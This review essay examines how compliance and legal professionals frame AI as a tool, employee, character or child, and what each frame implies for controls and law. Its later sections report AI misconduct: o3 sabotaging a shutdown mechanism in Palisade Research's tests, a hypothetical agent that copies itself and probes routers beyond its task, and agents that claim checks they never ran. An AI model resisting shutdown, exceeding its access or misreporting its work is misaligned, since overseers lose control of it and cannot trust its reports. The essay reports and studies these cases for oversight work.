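# How compliance professionals and regulators use everyday models of mind and work to reason about AI

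## Folk psychology and the four everyday models of AI

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behavior by their beliefs, wants, intentions and character. A manager uses it when explaining that a clerk paid the wrong supplier because she thought two similar names belonged to one company. Philosophers disagree about whether the practice amounts to a theory of the mind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), many think that moral and legal practice rests on it. Courts, for example, ask what a defendant knew, and auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent.

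People carry the habit over to machines. Auditors, compliance officers, lawyers and regulators now have to make decisions about AI systems that write, recommend and act, and comparing these systems to something familiar is often the quickest way to start understanding them. The four everyday models compare AI to a tool, an employee, a character with a personality, or a child being raised. Researchers have seldom studied how these professions use such comparisons, so arguments for or against each one have to draw on philosophy, professional guidance and tests of AI systems.

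A mental model is a person's working picture of how something functions, used to predict what it will do. A frame is a comparison or category that makes some questions about AI seem natural and others easy to miss. Two auditors can share the frame "this is software" but hold different mental models if only one of them expects the same invoice to produce the same answer every time. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human, and it comes in degrees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attributing agency, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain. Someone can talk about an AI system's plans without assuming that it feels anything. A control is a procedure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, such as a test, an access limit or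 a second signature.

The four frames are selected from a longer list. For instance, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) includes a scheme that classifies AI at work as a tool, servant, assistant or mediator, according to how much autonomy the AI has and how involved the human stays.

### What each profession has to decide

An auditor of company accounts has to decide whether the company's controls would prevent or catch a serious misstatement. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor tests whether each selected control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The auditor also tests whether the control actually operates that way and whether the person operating it has that authority and competence. This wording fits a human clerk, but the standard also covers automated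 controls, which auditors can generally expect to carry less risk if the IT controls around them are effective.

An AI system falls awkwardly between the two. It lacks both the professional competence of a qualified accountant and the regularity that makes ordinary automation reassuring. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) starts from this problem. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body that publishes a framework for internal control and is funded by five accounting and audit associations. COSO warns that generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, and advises companies to treat the AI's outputs as claims that need validation.

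The compliance officer must first decide whether the firm may use the system for this job at all, within what limits, and who inside the firm is responsible for it. Lawyers usually ask who bears the loss when something goes wrong and which existing body of law applies. They settle much of this by analogy, as *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons for AI, explains. Regulators choose which duties to impose on the developer, the firm that deploys the system, or the person who signs. They also have the least room to correct a poor comparison, because they write rules for thousands of systems that nobody in the agency has seen, while an auditor can still examine the particular system under review.

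### Predicting a system by its beliefs and goals

All four professions need to predict what a system will do, and folk psychology is one way to do so. People have long asked whether it is legitimate to use it on a machine. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) approached this question by describing three ways an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

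A chess computer's opponent could try to predict its moves from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett called the physical stance. This is hopeless for chess moves, but it can predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, the opponent would read the program and assume that every part works as intended. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That left the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the most reasonable move, and expects the machine to make it.

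Dennett (1981) described the method in *True Believers*. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The method works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

This works even though nobody has shown that a thermostat or a chess program has a mind, because the prediction relies only on the system's information and goals. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that the predicted move is the same whether one calls these beliefs and desires or an information store and goal specifications. The method works when something has already fitted the system's behaviour to its goals, as programmers did for the chess computer and natural selection did for animals. A correct prediction is therefore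 evidence of that fit, not of an inner life.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett raised it himself, with the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We can then predict that it will stay put, but we knew that already, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is worth adopting only where it yields a prediction we did not already have. The same test applies to claims about AI. "The system wants to be helpful" is useful only if it narrows down what the system will do in the next awkward case.

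Dennett's later essay made a much stronger claim, that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. Many people resist that claim. Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is, which fits the 1971 paper better than the 1981 one. They find no strong evidence that language models have intentions in the full sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that if beliefs are representations of what things are like and desires are representations of a state to bring about, there are good reasons to count many AI systems as having both. A person checking payments can leave this question open, since both sides could ascribe the same beliefs and desires to a system and make the same prediction.

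The intentional stance has a weakness that matters more to an auditor than to a chess player. A reviewer who asks only what a sensible system would do assumes that the system is well designed and working properly, and so cannot foresee the design flaws and breakdowns that controls exist to address. Dennett advised changing stance with one's role, using the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. He saw no inconsistency in switching, and a reviewer can switch too.

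There is now some direct evidence for language models, the systems behind most current AI agents. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They collected 16 outputs for each case, a mix of probability judgements and decisions. From one group of answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower, and their threshold for acting shifted when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

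The questions were one-off, with no suppliers, payments or chain of earlier actions, so the result applies only partly to an office system. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept the whole result and still deny that the models believe anything. The result matters in practice, though, because how well belief-talk predicts behaviour depends on the model. A firm that keeps the same name on the screen but moves its system to a cheaper model may lose some of that predictability.

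### One invoice agent under four comparisons

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. In an example adapted from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an agent in an accounts payable department reads the supplier, amount and due date off each invoice and finds the matching purchase order. It then drafts a short memo that lists any discrepancies and recommends that the manager approve, reject or hold the invoice. It can also ask the submitter for missing documents and queue an invoice for the next payment run, but it cannot release payments, which require a manager's signature.

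Now suppose that a supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent misreads the new discount line, and the memo recommends paying too much. (COSO describes a similar slip, in which a contract-reading system took the unfamiliar wording of a new template to mean "no discount".)

Under the tool frame, the agent is an instrument or product whose user or maker is responsible for the result. A reviewer will first ask how often the matching is right, and on which kinds of invoice. The controls come from careful engineering. The firm tests the agent on invoices with known answers before relying on it, sends low-confidence matches to a person, requires approval for any change to the settings, retests after every vendor update and redoes a sample of matches by hand. These controls have a good chance of catching the discount error. The remedy in COSO's example was similar, with automatic flags for new templates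 and a quarterly accuracy check.

People who use the tool frame tend to overlook that the agent acts without a user operating it, as when it sends messages or puts invoices in the queue. A test of matching accuracy does not cover these actions. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model may also follow instructions contained in the data it processes. COSO lists prompt injection, meaning text crafted to steer the system, among the risks of generative AI, and an outsider could put such text in an invoice.

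The employee frame treats the same agent as a member of staff with a role, permissions and a supervisor, which makes those gaps immediately visible. People using this frame start by asking what the agent may do without asking anyone, and who checks its work. The firm writes down the role, gives the agent access only to the records the job needs, sets a route for escalating unusual cases and separates the people who configure the agent from those who approve its output. The manager's signature is also part of this frame.

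But the comparison has limits. A manager who reads the memo as a colleague's finished work may check it less closely and, when it turns out wrong, blame the agent. Perceived accountability, meaning whom people hold responsible for a failure, then shifts to something that nobody can fine or dismiss. The comparison is also a poor guide to second opinions. A second human clerk is a real check, but a second copy of the same model may misread the discount line again, because separate runs of one model tend to have similar beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder found, even if their reasoning makes those beliefs diverge somewhat. A better check, which COSO suggests, is to compare the output with that of an independent model or a fixed, rule-based calculation.

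Well-written memos encourage reviewers to use the personality frame, in which the AI is a character with stable traits, such as honesty or caution, that predict its conduct. A reviewer using this frame wants to know whether the agent would say so if it were unsure. The tool frame would be unlikely to prompt this useful question, because people don't think of tools as candid. To test the agent's candor, the firm can plant flawed invoices, check whether the memos disclose the flaws, and repeat the exercise with different wording, senders and degrees of urgency.

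A reviewer risks error by inferring from "it flagged the planted errors" that "it is a careful agent", and then expecting the same care with invoices unlike any in the test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a change of context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. An agent that flags every gap on routine invoices might therefore let one pass when a covering note describes an urgent order that the finance chief has already cleared. Asking the agent whether it checked provides little evidence. For human staff, the PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of test and does not accept it alone as proof that a control works, and a line in an agent's memo stating that the amounts agree deserves no more credit. Even an honest answer might not have revealed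 the error in the discount case, because the agent misread the line and so may have had no doubt to report.

The parenting frame treats the AI as a child that people teach, correct and gradually give more freedom as they judge what it is ready to do alone. For example, an agent at first only suggests matches, and a person redoes all of them. Later it may queue small, routine invoices, and people widen its limits as its record grows and narrow them after mistakes. COSO gives a strict version for an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, several people must approve any change to that threshold, and staff sample the results afterwards.

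The comparison is flawed because a child who has learned something is still the same child next month, and an agent may not be. When a manager corrects the discount in one memo, the agent may learn nothing unless someone also changes its instructions, its settings or the underlying model. The vendor can also replace the model that earned the good record. In one of COSO's case examples, a vendor's update to text-recognition software made a contract-reading system worse. The legal team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", which happens when people give an agent more freedom step by step and their only argument for each step is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

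### When a comparison supports a sound control

Choosing controls doesn't require settling which of the four comparisons is literally true. A comparison supports a sound control if the control would work given how the system behaves and who can be held accountable.

If the payment software requires a manager's credentials, the agent cannot release money, whether it is more like a clerk, a calculator or a child, and the firm can discipline the person who signs. The signature alone is a more doubtful safeguard. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves an entry using only the AI's output from a control owner who redoes the match, on all items or a sample, and documents the review. A company that accepts the first kind of approval is relying on the AI and needs evidence about it. A manager who only reads the memo and signs can be held responsible, but has not checked the discount.

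The agent in the example from Wiles and colleagues receives a monthly performance review. The review may be an excellent measure of the agent's error rates, but it does not make the agent answer for its errors, so the firm still needs a person who answers for them.

Auditors already reason this way about controls. Under the PCAOB's standard, they base the choice of which controls to test on whether a control addresses the risk, "rather than on how the control is labeled". The labels meant here are ones such as "preventive" and "detective", not kinds of AI, but the reasoning applies well to AI too.

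Even if a control is judged on its merits, comparisons are useful because a reviewer has to think of a failure before asking whether any control covers it. Reviewers often rely on comparisons to do this, whether or not they notice. Freire and colleagues prefer to describe AI systems one capacity at a time. They offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. COSO likewise sorts generative AI into eight types of capability, and gives matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as an example of one of them. This method is probably better for drawing up a list of controls, but a list of capabilities won't cover every case. Faced with an invoice of a kind that nobody foresaw, the reviewer will still take the intentional stance, asking what the agent is likely to take the invoice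 for and what it is trying to get done.

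## Arguments over how comparisons shape law and oversight

When a legislature writes a comparison into a statute, it and every firm the statute covers may have to work with that comparison for decades. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore argued at length, mostly from precedent and example, about which comparisons belong in law.

### Where metaphors enter policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons, Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which metaphors have influence, from the invention of a technology to court cases about it.

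Comparisons between minds and machines first affect what people invent. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience, and philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" and worked on managing large systems. The US defense research agency DARPA, by contrast, ran a $1 billion program from 1983 to 1993 to build "machines that think".

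Metaphors affect who studies a technology. Comparing software code to legal text, for instance, gave legal scholars a reason to read code. Metaphors also affect what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, an approach that has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". When officials start drafting, a metaphor makes some legal instruments seem natural. If they think of AI as a product, they can turn to existing product safety law, although it may miss risks that arise during development and harms to rights that don't resemble consumer injuries.

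In the fifth stage, lawyers and judges apply existing law to new technology by analogy, which takes less work than rewriting the law and avoids reopening old compromises. In the copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics replied that the systems hold no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Comparisons could also affect whether chatbot makers are liable for what their chatbots write. US law shields online services from liability for what their users post, and a chatbot maker might get the same protection if courts treat the chatbot as a search engine rather than as the author of new text.

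Maas groups the 55 comparisons by what they describe: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. Each comparison raises its own policy concerns. "Tool" raises questions of reliability and engineering. "Agent" raises questions about incentives and the old problem of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. "Our creation" raises parental duties, by which Maas means what parents owe and the example they set. Maas does not discuss gradually releasing a child from supervision. The list does not include "employee", and the nearest entries are "agent", "labor substitute" and "slave". The review dates from 2023, when few firms had AI agents they could list as staff.

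### How much the metaphors cause

For over a decade the US military called the internet "cyberspace", one more domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, the label expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. That may be right, but a military that already wanted a larger role would also have had good reason to adopt the word, and its ambition would then explain both the word and the command. Separating these explanations would require a comparable country whose forces used a different word, or records of officials who changed their minds on hearing it. Maas's short account includes neither. The Soviet example compares two countries, but they differed in many ways besides their metaphors.

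The rulings on search engines are better evidence. In the mid-2000s, US courts hearing censorship claims about search engines tended to compare the search engines to newspaper editorials. An analogy in a judicial opinion is part of the court's stated reasons for its ruling, and newspapers have strong legal protection for what they choose to print. Even so, a judge may decide on the result first and then find an analogy to support it.

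An experiment can rule that out, and Maas cites one from 2011 that supports a weaker version of the claim. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health-style policies, but a majority of them still favored law and order. The metaphor had a real but limited effect, and the participants were not drafting a law or hearing from lobbyists.

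*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to direct evidence on officials. It examines the 18 reports that US state AI committees had published. Legislatures and governors set up these committees to study AI before writing rules. Illinois's committee compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts's invoked the space race. None of the reports gave attention to AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. Half the reports discussed systems that work worse for some groups than for others, compared with 17% of the papers.

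This is roughly what one would expect from people who think of AI as something like electricity, which has no goals but may reach some neighborhoods later than others. The researchers did not test whether the analogies produced the omission, though, and the participants may instead have shaped both the analogies and the list of risks. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

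A drafter can't solve the problem by replacing metaphors with a neutral definition of AI. Maas cites a study by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions while policymakers tend to define it by human-like performance, which may draw policymakers' attention toward future threats. Definitions can also become outdated. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could position them in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Maas advises asking which features a comparison emphasizes, which it hides, what follows from hiding them, and which agency's jurisdiction it favors. An auditor could use the first three questions to review a vendor's brochure.

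### The case for plainer verbs

Some critics would prefer to remove human-like language from law altogether. In Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), Brooke Tanner objects to statutes in which AI tools "make" consequential decisions. Such wording treats the system's output and a person's choice to use it as the same thing. A sentence like "the AI denied the claim" also leaves out people's choices about the training data, the objective, the threshold and the setting in which the system runs.

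Tanner's complaint about testing will be the most useful to auditors. An inspector can check a system against a purchasing specification that states the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerable error, but not against one that only says the system must "see an apple". The word "hallucination" is similarly imprecise, because people use it for missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulated training data and plausible text that nobody verified, each of which needs a different control.

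Vendors also benefit from this language, because a product that sounds intelligent is easier to sell. When the product fails, saying "the system decided" draws attention away from the company that configured and tested it. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, argue that terms such as "agent" and "hallucination" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a human-sounding one. "Agent" is especially likely to mislead lawyers. In agency law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the technical term requires neither personhood nor legal authority.

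But vendors can also benefit from calling AI a tool. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule for tools, under which the operator is responsible for harm unless the machine departed from its specification, in which case the manufacturer may be. A vendor facing an angry customer therefore has good reason to insist that it only supplied a tool.

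Tanner's remedy is for lawmakers to write that systems "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank", and to keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. They would also name the actors. Instead of "AI verifies identity", they would write that a particular contractor runs a face-matching algorithm at a defined threshold, and that a particular developer trained it on specified data.

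Tanner expects this to improve matters only "at the margin", and that seems right. Many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, and if a statute puts a duty on the firm that deploys a system, a loosely chosen verb elsewhere in the text will seldom remove that duty. Tanner gives no example of a firm that escaped liability because of a verb. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether such language changes whom people blame.

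The rewriting works well for the memo about the invoice agent. "The agent decided the invoice was fine" becomes "the system scored the match above the threshold the finance director had set, and the manager approved payment". It works less well for a message the agent sends to a submitter at midnight, because nobody set a threshold for that message. A drafter can write that the firm deployed a system with permission to send messages, which makes clear who is responsible, but the compliance officer still doesn't know what messages to expect.

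Lawyers can also fall into the habit that Tanner criticizes. Lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage brought a class action complaint against Google over the training of its Gemini model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, they cited, alongside other evidence, an admission from Gemini that its training data contained a particular book. That treats the model as a witness, but a model can produce a plausible statement about its own training whether or not the statement is true, just as the invoice agent can write that it checked the amounts whether or not it did.

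Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) challenge the critics in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, arguing that regulators and companies dismiss people's perceptions of AI as human-like by calling them user error, without showing that they have grounds to overrule those perceptions. They cite experiments in which the link between human-like cues and excessive trust depended on context. Their argument focuses on people who talk to chatbots at length, particularly neurodivergent people, so it does not undermine the drafting advice. It does weaken the case for any rule that assumes a human-sounding interface always makes its users careless.

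### What hammers and trend lines leave out

In Equitable Growth's *Analogies for AI policymaking* (2025), Sorelle Friedler and Marc Aidinoff, who both worked in the Biden White House's science office, offer policymakers a set of alternatives to human comparisons. They recommend using many comparisons but giving up the one to human intelligence. They argue that it draws attention away from what a system can do in a specific setting, and that narrow ideas of intelligence have long been used to rank people. They also defend Senator Ted Stevens, whom many people ridiculed in 2006 for calling the internet "a series of tubes". That comparison is useful for planning cables, though not for moderating content.

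They use a hammer to show how widely the methods can be applied. Once somebody has turned tenants, tumors or job applicants into rows of a spreadsheet, the same methods can be used on all of them, even when the rows leave out what matters. They use a trend line to explain prediction. A line fitted to whatever high school and college grades someone managed to collect will predict a new student's college grades, sometimes wrongly. A flowchart can do better if its first step is to check whether there was a pandemic while the student was in school. They describe a neural network as a flowchart with billions of boxes, each of which does a small calculation and passes on the result. For language models, they add a frequency table, which counts the phrases on the internet and gives the most likely next one.

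These comparisons work very well for much of the AI that regulators deal with. An examiner who thinks of a model as a trend line will ask whose data went into it and what it predicts. Those questions would expose the flaw in the health care tool that used past spending to predict patients' future risk. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients' care, the tool underrated their needs.

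The pictures fit the AI agents of 2026 much less well. A trend line only gives a number for someone to act on, while an agent acts, checks the result and tries something else. The frequency table describes at best the first phase of training. Developers then reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, which, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), teaches them to back out of dead ends, try other approaches and persist until they succeed. Counting phrases gives no reason to expect that persistence. The flowchart wrongly suggests that a patient reader could trace how a model works, when researchers still can't say what most of the numbers in a large model mean. An auditor who has only these pictures might never ask what an agent does when a missing permission blocks it.

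### Reading "wants" as a prediction

That last question is hard to phrase without mentioning goals. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, defend doing so. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring that thing about. Even *E. coli* bacteria change course toward nutrients and away from toxins, and nobody has to assume that they feel longing. They cite Dennett, who defends the intentional stance this way.

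That answers the complaint that talk of goals must assume an inner life, but not Tanner's worry about how readers will interpret a law. Scholars can define "want" in a footnote, but courts in many jurisdictions give statutory terms their ordinary meaning, as Maas notes, and in ordinary English a thing that wants something has a mind. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different documents. Risk assessments can refer to goals, because assessors have to foresee what the system will try to do, while rules should name the people and firms involved, since one of them will have to answer for the result.

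Arbel and colleagues go further and want the law to apply to the AI itself. Deployers often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do, so making deployers liable won't prevent every harm. They compare relying on deployers' liability alone to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee. If an agent pursues goals and adjusts its behavior in response to penalties, they argue, the law can deter it by imposing them. Other scholars disagree. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. The Wal-Mart comparison also rests on the assumption that the law can find a single employee with one set of aims.

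### Which copy is the agent?

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI app improve a slow home internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved the connection. The number of AI agents involved depends on whether one counts models, copies, or groups with a common goal.

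Arbel and colleagues call tracing each action to a responsible human "thin" identity. This is the more familiar part of the problem, and they compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that caused the harm. To show why this matters, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one prospers, Anna will willingly confess to everything. A court would need to know how the twins' goals relate, which is very hard to find out with AI. Copies may share a goal or compete. An agent's model, instructions and memory may change gradually until nothing of the original remains. Two copies can also behave alike while pursuing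 different goals.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk that a model will evade human control. It does not specify how to attribute the evasion when a system runs as millions of copies or starts other agents. An experiment by Palisade Research suggests that the answer may differ between models. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, but resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The results could also mean that the models are sensitive to prompt wording.

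The same puzzle arises in an accounts department when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent with a good record, or when a manager ends one faulty session and the next starts with the same model and instructions. Comparing the agent to an employee or a child doesn't help here, because each of those is one person in one body. For a firm's own rules, the most workable unit is probably the deployment, meaning one model version together with its instructions, tools, data access and permissions, and a named person who owns it. If any of these changed significantly, the firm would test the deployment as a new agent. Investigators would still need logs of single sessions, and the developer's duties would still apply to the model. This approach doesn't show where the agent's goals reside, but a firm can switch off a faulty deployment without knowing that.

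Arbel and colleagues prefer to let the agents organize themselves. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and every act would need a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp and so to its owners. Because AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with something to lose.

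The register and the certificates would be useful regardless of the rest. The self-sorting is an untested economic conjecture, and Arbel and colleagues note a weak point. An owner whose AIs have different goals can take the assets out as dividends and wind up the A-corp, unless it performs well enough that the owner would rather pay the AIs a kind of salary. Without that salary, the AIs have much less reason to protect the assets, and a fine would deter them much less.

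### Between tool and person

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites two models of accountability that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh described in 2025. The law could tie each agent to a responsible human, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets to pay judgments. Existing law strongly favors the first. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They found that every jurisdiction that had ruled on the question classed AI as an object. When an object does damage, courts look for a subject to hold responsible, such as the maker of a faulty car or the owner of a dog that bites. Alexander and colleagues expect this approach to produce convoluted rulings as systems become more autonomous, and they think the law may have to treat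 some future systems as subjects.

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties from which a society can pick, so that courts could sanction an AI that has no vote and that nobody considers conscious. Their test case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law lets courts arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and the researchers suggest that courts could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software in the same way. They also cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has been a legal person since 2017.

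Alexander and colleagues read these precedents differently. A suit against a ship, or against 422 casks of wine in an 1828 US case, lets a court settle claims to property whose owners are absent or unknown, without holding the property responsible for anything. Where a river has legal personhood, they argue, the person is really an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river. On this reading, the ship precedent supports a more modest reform than Leibo and colleagues propose, since a court could seize an ownerless agent's money without first making the agent a person.

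A third proposal, Ning and Ding's *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), sorts systems into tiers by scoring each from minimal to deep on its computing, physical presence, social involvement and thinking. Factory robots and recommendation algorithms would be subject to stricter product liability. The makers and deployers of AI companions and tutors would owe duties of care, and deeply integrated future systems might receive limited legal personhood. Assessors would repeat the scoring after major updates or about a year of use, because a cleaning robot can become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change.

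Ning and Ding give priority to social involvement, which makes much more sense for a care robot than for an agent in a finance department. An agent that moves money without talking to anyone would probably land in their lowest tier, where they assume that failures trace back to specific technical malfunctions. Their middle tier, which includes autonomous customer agents, would bring rights such as protection against "arbitrary deactivation". A compliance officer who may need to switch such an agent off immediately will want to know who decides what counts as arbitrary.

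The best-known objection to legal personhood for AI is that people will use it to avoid responsibility. Ning and Ding report that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn of "responsibility laundering", in which people use an AI with legal standing to shield themselves, much as some already use companies. Legislatures in Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person.

The objection is more serious if the AI's liability replaces the human's instead of adding to it. When an employee injures someone in the course of work, the victim can often pursue both the employee and the employer. An A-corp could follow that pattern, since Arbel and colleagues would allow its owners to be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Leibo and colleagues borrow a riskier device from Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and the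 owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance that an agent must have to cover damage. Victims could count on some payment, but if the modern version kept the Roman limit, an owner could put a small fund behind a dangerous agent and avoid paying for any damage beyond it.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, because sponsors die, disappear, or claim they could not have foreseen what the agent did. A legislature could deal with that claim by making sponsors liable without proof of fault, as the law already does for the owners of some animals, but it has no such easy answer when a sponsor cannot be found. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions on the agent also have a gap, because a sanctioned agent can copy itself and return with fresh credentials, as the owners of a failed company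 sometimes start a new one to escape its debts. They propose a register of agents, and in one version the registrar first verifies the human operator's identity.

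## What surveys and interviews find professionals saying AI is

We found no study in which researchers asked auditors, compliance officers, lawyers or regulators whether they think of AI as a tool, an employee, a character or a child. Anyone can look up the comparisons used in statutes and court rulings, but finding out which ones auditors and compliance officers use at work requires asking them.

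The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked other groups what they think AI is, or who interviewed these professions about something else. Auditors have talked about AI in interviews about their skills and jobs, and lawyers in interviews about confidentiality. Their comparisons are useful because nobody prompted them, but they don't show how common a view is in a profession. Regulators hardly appear in this research.

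### What the public says AI is like

The largest collection of comparisons comes from the American public. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, missing four months because of technical problems. The samples matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." with what they thought was the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers told participants that the aim was to learn how people were thinking, not to test accuracy. After discarding invalid answers, including 276 that resembled ChatGPT's answers, the researchers had about 11,790 metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

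| Comparison | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife | 10% | No significant trend |
| Brain | 10% | No significant trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant or employee | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

Only 22% of the answers were tools, assistants or children. The tool frame is probably more common than its 10% suggests, though, because people also operate or consult search engines, computers and libraries (another 5%). Counting these brings the share to about 31%.

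The personality frame barely appears in these results, possibly because of how the question was worded. "AI is like" is much easier to finish with "a child" than with "honest" or "cautious". The group of metaphors closest to a personality description is "friend". Cheng and colleagues looked for traits indirectly, by scoring how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound. They also had a language model estimate whether a human or a non-human pronoun suited each metaphor better ("He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher"). Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%.

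Some answers show how a comparison could affect what people check. One respondent called AI a very smart calculator that still needs the right input, which makes a wrong answer look like the user's mistake. Another called it a good to average personal assistant that gets tasks right most of the time, which is a reason to check its work. Those who chose a child often described how it learns and grows, but this leaves out the gradual release from supervision on which the parenting frame's controls are based.

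People's metaphors for AI were correlated with their attitudes toward it. Age, gender, race, use of AI tools and the month of the survey explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a thief, for example, tended to trust it less. This doesn't show that metaphors affect trust, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

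*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI experts and members of the public had similar perceptions of AI but expressed them slightly differently. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the University of Maryland interviewed 20 experts and 25 members of the public. Both groups described AI by reference to "humanness", the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent actors. When they discussed ethics, both talked about AI as something that people make and use.

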